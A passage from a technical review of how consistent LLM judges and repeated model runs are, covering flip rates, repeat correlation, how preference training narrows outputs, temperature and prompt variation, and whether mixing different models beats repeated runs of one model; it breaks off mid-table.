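Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports what looks like the opposite problem, with repeated runs giving different verdicts. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1, and could choose either response or call a tie. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict, a share called the *flip rate*.

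Most flips came from a minority of questions. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so on a typical question 47 or 48 of the 50 runs agreed. But eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% for each judge, mainly in coding, writing and reasoning. Yagubyan had deliberately picked pairs of similar quality, which the judges scored on average at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so close calls were more common than they would be in ordinary grading.

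The highest flip rate for any question was 56%, and the most common verdict on that question was a tie. With three possible verdicts, the rate can exceed the 50% of a coin toss and reach 67%.

Some flips also have causes other than the random draws. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, and a judge that favours whichever response comes first will change its verdict when the order changes. At a temperature of 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical noise on the server. If the order still varied in that test, it could explain some of them too. One question still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0, which is about what a judge would produce by always picking the first response.

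The two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Yagubyan lists the flip rate and winning verdict for every question, which is enough to estimate a rough repeat correlation, ρ, for GPT-4o-mini if we ignore ties. Two runs on the same question agree about 82% of the time, while two runs on different questions would name the same side about 58% of the time. Dividing this 24-point difference by the 42 points between 58% and full agreement gives a ρ of about 0.57. Ten runs would then be worth about 1.6 independent ones, which is within the range that Zhang and Martinez found. The match is only approximate, because the pairs have no true label and this ρ therefore covers all questions.

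High correlation and frequent flips can therefore occur in the same data. The model nearly always gives the same verdict on most items, so extra runs add almost nothing there, but on a few items its verdict varies and a single run is unreliable. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, three runs did so about 90% of the time, and eleven runs 95%. For the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure how quickly the verdict settles, but the study had no human labels for these pairs, so we can't tell whether the settled verdict is right.

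### Does preference training narrow the answers?

Part of the similarity between runs may come from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. They start with a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it on example answers, and *preference training* then makes it more likely to give the kind of answer raters prefer. The two best-known methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without RLHF's separate reward model.

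There is a mathematical reason to expect narrowing. RLHF and DPO reward preferred answers but add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the starting model. With two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of raters who prefer A, the best solution to that objective is:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) concludes from this kind of analysis that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority's preference. It puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. Real training may stop well short of the optimum that this calculation assumes.

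Raters' tastes could narrow the answers further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If so, even accurate preference data would favour conventional answers.

The best-known demonstration that repeated runs produce similar responses is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same question had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical.

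That sounds extreme next to the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by responses to unrelated questions, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy. Two responses to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The original study's same-question pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. Without human responses to the same prompt, we can't tell whether people would vary more. Neither study compares models before and after preference training.

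Studies that do make that comparison find that answers become less varied, though preference training is only partly responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

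| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before preference training began, probably because its example answers came from only two other models. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of its diversity but was much less accurate on most tasks.

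Karouzos and colleagues link this narrowing to how much voting helps. On GSM8K, the school maths test, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think version's by 0.4 points. Much of that difference arises because Think had little room to improve. Its single answers were already 93% accurate, compared with 56% for the base model. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because two versions were both about 49% accurate on them. The version with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every version's accuracy.

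In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a simpler test. They asked models to pick among options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the distance between the requested and actual shares, where 0 is a perfect match. In OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series, the distance grew from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model that had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Further pretraining on code, which contains no instructions to follow, did not increase the distance.

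Results also vary from model to model. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that all ten had the same meaning for 40% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for a base model. Tulu-3, which also went through preference training, showed almost no such effect. The 40% figure depends on how answers are judged to have the same meaning, and another method gave 79%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the answers either, and can leave a model less or more varied than the texts it was meant to imitate.

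None of these studies measured ρ on a labelling task before and after training. The nearest evidence is a survey test by Jang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o answered opinion questions on a five-point scale in the role of a described person. For 57% of the person-question pairs, all 50 runs at temperature 1 gave the same answer, so seed-based workers would have cast identical votes.

### Raising the temperature

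The simplest way to get more varied runs is to raise the temperature, but this does little when one token scores far above the rest. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more between the scores of the top two tokens in some of their tests. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 gives the second token a chance of less than one in a million. At 2, the highest setting the service allows, the chance is about one in 1,100. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17. With a gap of 3.75, the smallest they saw, going from 1 to 2 raises the second token's chance from 2% to 13%.

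A higher temperature also makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not they are sensible, so each run tends to become less accurate. In the yes-or-no tests in *Two Calls, Two Moments*, voting across runs of a Llama model at a high temperature never matched the accuracy of a single run at a low temperature.

Niimi's follow-up experiment is a more favourable case. Five workers running Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own seed and example review, rated restaurant reviews. Niimi chose the examples from a pool of 18,000 reviews in two ways. He picked *random* examples by chance. For *representative* examples, he sorted the pool into five groups of reviews with similar content and took the most central review from each. The F1 score here is averaged over the five possible star ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

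| Examples | Temperature | Average worker, F1 | Median of five, F1 | Average worker, accuracy | Best worker, accuracy | Median of five, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.596 | 70.7% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.591 | 66.2% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Representative | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 70.7% | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| Representative | 1.5 | 0.485 | 0.636 | 61.0% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

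With representative examples, the higher temperature raised the ensemble's F1 from 0.557 to 0.636 and its accuracy by 4.8 points, even though the average worker got worse. With random examples, the workers also got worse, but the ensemble did not improve. Niimi concludes that good examples and a high temperature work best together.

Each worker's seed and example always changed together, so the design can't show which one made the runs differ. Most of the apparent drop in accuracy at the higher temperature comes from worker 4, which did worst at 1.5 with both sets of examples, possibly because of a reset seed. Without worker 4, average accuracy falls by only about one point with either set of examples. Running all 25 combinations of five seeds and five examples would separate the effect of the seed from that of the example.

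Niimi also used only one set of examples of each kind. The significance tests show that the difference between the ensembles is unlikely to be due to which reviews were tested, but they can't rule out that the five representative examples happened to be good or that the five random ones happened to be poor.

The ensemble beat its best worker in only one of the four settings, by 0.6 points of accuracy. Without testing, nobody knows which worker will be best, so taking the median still protects against a bad choice. Someone with a few hundred labelled reviews could instead test the five examples, keep the best one, and pay for one run per review rather than five.

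Niimi also tried putting all five representative examples into a single prompt. One run of that prompt reached 69.2% at the lower temperature and 64.2% at the higher one, well below the best ensemble's 76.2%. But the ensemble used five runs, and he didn't test five runs of the longer prompt.

### Rewording the prompt and adding personas

Changing the prompt between runs can change the model's preferred answer, which a new seed cannot do. When Yagubyan gave the two judges a second prompt that reworded the task, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But the second prompt also told the judges to think step by step, and with 20 runs per prompt, some close verdicts would have changed by chance.

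Larger models seem to react less to small changes in wording. Zhang and Martinez's first two prompts differ only in the request for a difficulty rating. This difference changed the number of accepting runs by more than two out of ten on over 20% of the items for the two smallest models, but on 2% or less for the two largest. If that holds more widely, small changes in wording will do little to make a strong judge's runs more varied.

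Jang and colleagues tried rewording prompts for survey questions. They described 100 people to GPT-4o, asked it to answer 100 questions as each of them, and compared its answers with real responses from the Pew Research Center's surveys. With a fixed prompt, the average distance from the real distribution was 0.46, meaning that 46% of the answers would have to change to match it. Shuffling the order of the options and varying the wording between calls reduced this distance by 21%, without any extra calls. Asking the model once to state the distribution, without describing any people, reduced it to 0.22. By contrast, stated percentages did badly on the research-quality scores discussed earlier.

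That experiment can't show how rewording affects accuracy, because a survey has no right answer for each call. On yes-or-no questions with known answers, rewording can reduce accuracy a lot. In the earlier test with the small model Phi, a vote of three runs with random wording and a high temperature was less accurate than asking the plain question once.

A *persona* is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They also tried four other rewordings of the prompt, including one that asked the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. All five increased the measured spread of the responses, and the poet persona increased it most. With that persona, one measure of how many directions a single model's responses vary in rose by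 66%.

It is less clear that the models produced more distinct ideas. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of responses that fitted no category about doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether the metaphors were good. The result is at most suggestive for labelling, because an unusual star rating is probably a mistake, whereas an unusual metaphor can be a success.

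### Several interpretations of one question

Runs can also differ in how the model interprets the question. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) judged that about a third of a sample of questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, were ambiguous. They had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each question, had one model answer all three, and took a vote among its answers. For comparison, they had three different models answer the same interpretation and took a vote among their answers.

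They conclude that different interpretations lead to better votes than different models. Their measure is the gap between a vote and its own best member. For the OpenAI models, voting over interpretations ended up 1.4 points below the best member on average, and voting over models 3.7 points below. The actual accuracies, with GPT-4 as the single model, give a less flattering picture:

| Test | GPT-4, original question | GPT-4, one interpretation | GPT-4, vote over three interpretations | Vote over three OpenAI models |
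|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.4% | 69.8% to 79.6% | 77.9% | 77.3% |
| StrategyQA | 74.9% | 62.6% to 70.6% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| PubMedQA | 68.5% | 77.3% to 79.1% | 81.8% | 92.8% |

On the first two tests, GPT-4 did best when it answered the original question once. The interpretations made its single answers less accurate, by up to 12 points, and the vote recovered only part of the loss. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, interpretations did help GPT-4, but the vote over models was far better. That vote included an older GPT-3.5 model that scored between 96% and 99% on its own. This score is odd next to GPT-4's and may reflect the test or the way the program read the answers more than the model's ability. With either GPT-3.5 model in place of GPT-4, the vote over models also won on BoolQ and StrategyQA.

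The Llama results, which show the largest gains from interpretations, contain an error or an unexplained step. Llama 2 answered 9.4%, 8.0% and 9.7% of the BoolQ questions correctly under the three interpretations. Scores that far below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggest that the program often failed to find an answer in the text. A vote can be right only if at least one of the three answers is right, so its accuracy here can't exceed the sum of the three scores, 27.1%, but the paper reports 39.4%.

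Voting over three interpretations requires generating the interpretations and then three answers. Rosales and Miret didn't compare this with three ordinary runs of the original question, so the experiment doesn't show whether interpretations add anything beyond what new seeds would.

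## Do different models beat repeated runs of one model at the same cost?

Different models tend to make less similar mistakes than repeated runs of one model. But replacing some of the best model's runs with another model's usually lowers the average quality of the answers. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how close the models are in accuracy. Most of the tests below compare ensembles with the same number of runs, which cost the same only if the models have similar prices.

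### The case for one strong model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for using a single model. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models (the proposers) each answer a request, and another model (the aggregator) reads their answers and writes a new one. Earlier versions used a different model for each proposer. The paper compares this with Self-MoA, in which all the proposers are runs of the same model.

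The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of real user requests. A GPT-4-based judge compares each response with one from GPT-4, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for response length. An aggregator scored 59.1 when it merged one response from each of six open models, and 65.7 when it merged six responses from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B.

WizardLM scored 53.1 on its own, while the other five models scored between 25.4 and 43.9. The six models in the mixture averaged 37.3, almost 16 points below WizardLM. Merging their answers still beat a single WizardLM answer by 6.0 points, but merging six WizardLM answers gained about twice as much.

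Li and colleagues then took three small models, each the best of the three on one of three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, CRUX involves predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs, and MATH consists of competition problems. Every ensemble in this experiment had six proposers and the same general-purpose aggregator.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
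| Best model for the task, one run | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Self-MoA with the best model for the task | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Self-MoA beat all 13 mixtures on all three tests, though only by 0.1 points on MMLU. But on MATH, a single run of the maths model scored higher than either kind of ensemble. The aggregator was much weaker at maths than the model whose answers it was merging, and it probably replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

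To find out why mixing lost, the researchers varied the models and the temperature to get more than 70 sets of proposers for each test. They measured quality as the average accuracy of the six proposers, and diversity as the effective number of distinct answers among the six. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. The same increase in diversity went with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. More diversity usually means lower quality, because making the answers more varied tends to mean using weaker models or a higher temperature. The best results came from sets with high quality and fairly low diversity.

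*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports an example of weak members lowering accuracy. Three proposers with 70 billion parameters each, in two rounds of merging, reached 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A larger set-up, with three proposers of that size and two with 8 billion parameters each, reached only 67.5%.

### When nobody knows which model is best

Self-MoA requires the user to know which model to repeat. Li and colleagues examined this by treating the three tests as one mixed task, with questions not labelled by type. The natural choice is then the model with the best average, which was the coding model. Six runs of it scored 59.69%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and both combined the coding model with the maths model. The other 11 did worse. The two small gains could easily be chance, since they were the best of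 13 results on the same questions.

Recognising the type of question and using the best model for it would have helped far more. Six runs of the best model for each test, combined by the same aggregator, averaged 62.73%.

A second experiment used two models with almost equal single-run accuracy on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%) and Qwen2-7B (66.2%). Merging six Llama runs gave 71.3%, six Qwen runs 69.0%, and three runs of each 70.7%. Li and colleagues present this as another result in favor of Self-MoA, because the six Llama runs scored highest. But a 0.2-point difference in single-run accuracy is a poor basis for choosing Llama. Choosing one of the two models at random would have given 70.1% on average, slightly less than the mixture.

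All these models date from 2024. WizardLM was an easy choice because it led the others by at least nine points, so the AlpacaEval result may not hold for models whose scores are closer.

### Why disagreement helps an average

When the answers are numbers, an exact identity describes the trade-off. Aitchison and colleagues, whose study of AI forecasters comes up again below, set it out in an appendix:

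squared error of the ensemble = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of the members from the ensemble's answer

The ensemble's answer here is the plain mean of its members' answers. The last term measures how much the members disagree, and it can't be negative. The identity holds because each member's error is the ensemble's error plus the difference between that member's answer and the ensemble's. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the differences above and below the mean cancel.

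Suppose two models forecast an event that then happens, so the right answer is 1. One gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the disagreement term is 0.2² = 0.04. The ensemble's squared error is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, which equals (1 − 0.7)².

Now suppose that the second forecast comes from another run of the first model, which gives 0.88. The disagreement term is only 0.0001, so averaging barely reduces the error, but the ensemble's squared error is still only 0.012 because both forecasts were already accurate. The identity implies that an ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, though it can be higher than the best member's.

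### Correlated errors in Fermi estimates

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measures how similar errors are between repeated answers from one model and between different models. It uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters each answered 529 questions roughly 350 times, giving 2.5 million answers.

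The true values ranged from 10^−29 to 10^90, so the researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its runs share, and the run's deviation from that average.

For the median model, the part of the error shared by its runs made up 90.6% of the variance in errors. Over all questions, the errors of two runs of one model on the same question had a correlation of 0.906, which is the numerical counterpart of the repeat correlation ρ. For runs of two different models, the correlation was 0.591. By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirty runs are worth 1.10 independent runs at a correlation of 0.906 and 1.65 at 0.591.

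Averaging thirty runs of one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the errors on each question had been independent and centred on the true answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. It was smaller because a model's runs, though independent on any given question, were scattered around the wrong number.

A mixture of the five models closest in accuracy, with one run each, had 6.6% less error than five runs of a single one of those models, averaged across the five. It also had slightly less error than five runs of the best of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

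Fortuna and Bertalanič then scored 4,928 mixed teams of five runs, each drawn from two to five of the 15 models. Nearly all beat the average of their members' single-model teams, but only 4% beat five runs of their best member. None was significantly better than five runs of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate of the 15 models. Among teams of five different models, error depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and very little on how correlated their errors were (−0.10).

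Shared biases also limited the benefit of mixing models, because averaging cannot cancel them. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million for the median model. Their average errors also leaned towards overestimates.

These figures are for small and medium-sized models with their reasoning modes switched off. One of the two prompts required the model to write its answer before its reasoning. If a model reasons at length before answering, its answers might vary more from run to run, which would make repeated runs more useful.

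Similarly, averaging several guesses by one person helps less than averaging the guesses of different people, according to a 2008 paper by Vul and Pashler that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite. They also cite a 2009 study by Herzog and Hertwig, in which averaging one person's guesses helped more when the person reconsidered the question from a different premise. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a new prompt. In the Fermi study, giving each of five models its own template for breaking down the problem reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tested.

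### How much worse can the second model be?

The two correlations allow a rough answer. Suppose a user has one run of model A and can afford one more, from either A or a weaker model B. Take the typical size of A's errors (their root mean square) as 1 and that of B's as k, and assume for now that both models' errors average zero over the questions. The variance of an average of two errors is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, all divided by four. The expected squared error is therefore:

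- two runs of A: (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.906) / 4 = 0.953
- one run of A and one of B: (1 + k² + 2 × 0.591 × k) / 4

If B is as good as A (k = 1), the second line gives 0.796, about 17% less than 0.953. The two options are equally good when k² + 1.182k = 2.812, or k = 1.187. A second run of A is therefore the better choice only if B's errors are more than about 19% larger than A's, or about 41% larger in squared error.

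In general, with a correlation of r within model A and s between the models, the break-even point is:

k = √(s² + 1 + 2r) − s

The Fermi study measured both correlations on several sets of questions, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Questions | Number | Two runs of one model | Runs of two models | Model B's errors can be larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| realFP | 529 | 0.906 | 0.591 | 19% |
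| realFP, one prompt throughout | 529 | 0.913 | 0.601 | 18% |
| Science Olympiad | 500 | 0.887 | 0.557 | 20% |
| Counting objects in containers | 15 | 0.733 | 0.368 | 24% |

The allowance depends heavily on how different the models are. If the correlation between models were 0.8 instead of 0.591, B's errors could be only 6% larger than A's. The number of runs matters much less. Comparing unlimited runs split evenly between A and B with unlimited runs of A alone gives an allowance of about 20% on the first set of questions.

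The calculation helps explain why no mixture beat gpt-oss-20b. The five models of similar accuracy had errors roughly 30% to 40% larger than gpt-oss-20b's, well beyond the break-even point. The comparison is approximate because the study reports average absolute errors, with very large errors capped, while the formula uses squared errors.

The plain average also gives B the same weight as A. With the best possible weights, B could have errors up to 30% larger than A's and still be worth more than a second run of A, but with errors that large it should get only about a fifth of the weight. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which analysed 767,520 answers to multiple-choice questions and a set of digital forensics tasks, found a similar pattern for votes. Equal weights worked well for models with similar accuracy but different strengths. When the two most accurate models on the forensics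 tasks differed widely in accuracy, mixing them helped only if the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

The errors in the Fermi estimates don't average zero, as assumed above. If A and B share the same bias, averaging doesn't remove it, whether over runs of A alone or over both models, so mixing brings a smaller percentage gain. For example, a shared bias half the size of A's other errors would reduce the 17% gain from an equally good model to about 13%. B's allowance shrinks if B has a larger bias in the same direction as A's, and grows if the biases are in opposite directions, because they then partly cancel.

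### Forecasting world events

Aitchison and colleagues argue for mixing different models, based on tests of models much closer to the current frontier. They had five models forecast the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, such as whether Discord would announce plans to go public by a certain date. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained on other forecasting questions. On the tournament's scale, always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

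Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were very similar. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points. The best mixture of the three gave the fine-tuned model 56% of the weight, Gemini 26% and GPT-5 18%.

They then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the five models. The best split was two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The best team without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points worse, compared with 0.6 points worse without the fine-tuned model and less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or Gemini. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

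The search for the best team excluded any team that took all five forecasts from one model, so the paper's claim that the best team never does this follows from the search rules. The researchers had drawn only three forecasts per model for each question, and they allowed at most three from any one model in a team. This ruled out 25 of the 126 possible teams, including all five that used a single model.

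The comparison also doesn't match the number of runs. Under the paper's formula, each model's weight applies to the average of its three forecasts. The winning team of "five" therefore uses twelve forecasts, while a single model's score is based on three. Because the runs are highly correlated, the extra ones probably help little, but they favour the mixtures.

A bigger concern is that the researchers chose the best team and measured its score on the same 113 questions. The best of 101 teams will look better than it is, since some of its lead comes from luck on those questions. The paper gives no confidence intervals and treats the exact gains as only indicative. A more convincing test would compare the chosen team with five runs of the best single model on a later tournament.

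### Votes with equal numbers of runs

Voting has an advantage that the identity for averages doesn't cover. Two models can each favour a wrong answer and still get the question right together. Suppose the right answer to a maths problem is 12, and two models answer as follows:

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 15 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
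| 18 | 10% | 50% | 30% |

With enough runs, a vote among runs of A always chooses 15, and a vote among runs of B always chooses 18. A vote among runs of both models chooses 12, which adding more runs of either model alone could not achieve.

Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) tested votes like this with equal budgets in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* Their method, ModelSwitch, gives each model the same share of the runs. It starts with one model and stops if all of that model's answers agree. Otherwise it runs the next model and takes a weighted vote over all the answers. With two models, stopping early doesn't change the result if ties go to the first model.

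On MathBench, a set of maths questions, 16 runs split between Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini reached 79.7%. Sixteen runs of Gemini alone reached 75.3%, and sixteen of GPT-4o mini reached 72.7%. Splitting the runs beat voting with the better model alone on all six tests in the study, and early stopping cut the number of runs by 34% on average. In another experiment, two small open models together reached 75% on MathBench with 48 runs, while the better of the two reached 73.7% with 512.

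This is the clearest equal-budget result in favour of mixing, but part of the gain may come from how the votes were weighted. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to models whose answers agreed with each other and to models with a better record, while the single-model votes were unweighted. The models also date from 2024, and the two main ones scored about the same on a single run of MathBench (72.7% and 71.7%).

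*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) found no clear benefit from pooling votes across several models instead of taking the same number of votes from the best one on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems. On the validation questions, the pooled vote did worse than even a single answer from the best model. On the test questions, it did better than the best model's votes from five votes onwards, but at nine votes the 95% interval for its lead ran from −1.3 to +3.5 points.

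When models are combined without regard to their accuracy, a majority vote usually fails to beat the best model in the group. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 20 to 30 models on each of three tests. The vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA, and 0.61% on MuSiQue, which asks questions that need several facts. In every group, some member correctly answered a question that the best one got wrong, but the other two were rarely both right on such questions. These figures cover all combinations, including many that users would have little reason to pick, so they are weak evidence about a careful choice of three similar models. However, the paper compared the vote with only one run of the best member, and three runs might have been harder to beat.

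Repeated runs also did poorly at estimating numbers from photographs. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products, with 100 photographs of each. For the two weight tasks, they also ran each model 75 times per photograph, 15 times at each of five temperatures. The 75 runs were only slightly more accurate than one answer at temperature 0. The median of one answer from each of the three models was clearly more accurate, and it cost less than 75 separate requests to one model.

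In one example from that study, Llama 3.2 guessed a person's weight too high while Qwen2 and GPT-4o-mini guessed too low, so the median was closer to the true weight than any of them. Mixing helps most when models have opposite biases like these. But on some tasks, a single model had a lower error than the three together. Talebirad and colleagues recommend the mixture mainly because no model was best on every task, and with a mixture the user doesn't have to identify the best one in advance.

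### When another model merges or picks the answers

When an aggregator combines the answers, the result also depends on how well it uses them. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, varied the input to one aggregator on 200 questions from FRAMES, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. One set of candidate answers came from three weaker models, and another came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5.

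| What the aggregator saw | Three weaker models | Three stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| No other answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One model's answer, once | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One model's answer, three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| One answer from each of the three | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The third row resembles repeated runs that always agree. Replacing the copies with answers from different models added 2.7 points for the weaker group and 3.3 for the stronger one. Replacing the weaker group with the stronger one added 20.5 points, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their variety. The 58.7% for copied answers is an average across the three models, and copies from the best model alone might have scored higher.

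Kim also tested real repeated runs, but compared groups of three runs with groups of two different models. On FRAMES, the aggregator did about as well with either kind of group as it did alone. On a second test, three runs lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points and two different models lowered it by 3.0, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. These results don't show which kind of group is better at the same cost.

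An aggregator can also pick one answer instead of writing a new one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared three runs of Claude Opus with one run each of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging code to writing poems. A panel of three other models picked the best of the three answers and then compared it with a single Opus answer. The panel's pick from the different models won 81% of these comparisons, and its pick from the three Opus runs won 51%.

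The panel that judged the answers had also picked them, so it was partly grading its own choices. With two independent judges, the win rate for the different models fell to 61%. The three Opus runs scored exactly 50% because the judges called every comparison a tie. Perhaps the Opus answers were equally good, but the judges may also not be very sensitive, since they never found a difference between separately written poems.

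The same three different models won only 50% when each of them voted for the best answer, and 18% when another model merged their answers into one. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Self-MoA beat mixtures. In their model, a picker has a quality between 0, which is no better than choosing at random, and 1, which means always finding the best answer. A mixed team beats repeated runs of the best model only if the picker's quality is above:

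(quality of the best model − average quality of the team) / (average quality of the team's best answer − average quality of the team)

If the best model scores 80, the mixed team averages 74 and the best of its three answers averages 86, the threshold is (80 − 74) / (86 − 74), or 0.5. A picker below the threshold chooses the worse models' answers too often. By this reasoning, merging gains nothing from a mixed team because it works like a very poor picker.

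The experiment can't fully test that explanation, because the researchers tried the three Opus runs with the judging panel but not with voting or merging. The explanation also fits poorly with Li and colleagues' results. WizardLM's single answer scored 53.1, while merging answers from six different models scored 59.1 and merging six WizardLM runs scored 65.7. Neither merge could have beaten the single answer if repeated runs were interchangeable and merging worked like picking one answer badly.

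## How independent are different models from one another?

Different models are also far from independent. Their errors can overlap so much that a panel of nine provides only about as much information as two independent voters. Repeated runs of one model therefore compare worse with Condorcet's ideal of independent voters than with the panels users could assemble.

### Nine judges from seven developers

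In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference. In two data sets, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Each model answered 1,000 items per data set, once, at temperature 0.

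Kohli then computed the error correlation for all 36 pairs of models. On MNLI it averaged 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, where the models picked the better of two responses.

| Data set | Error correlation | Effective number | Vote of nine | Best single model | Predicted for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
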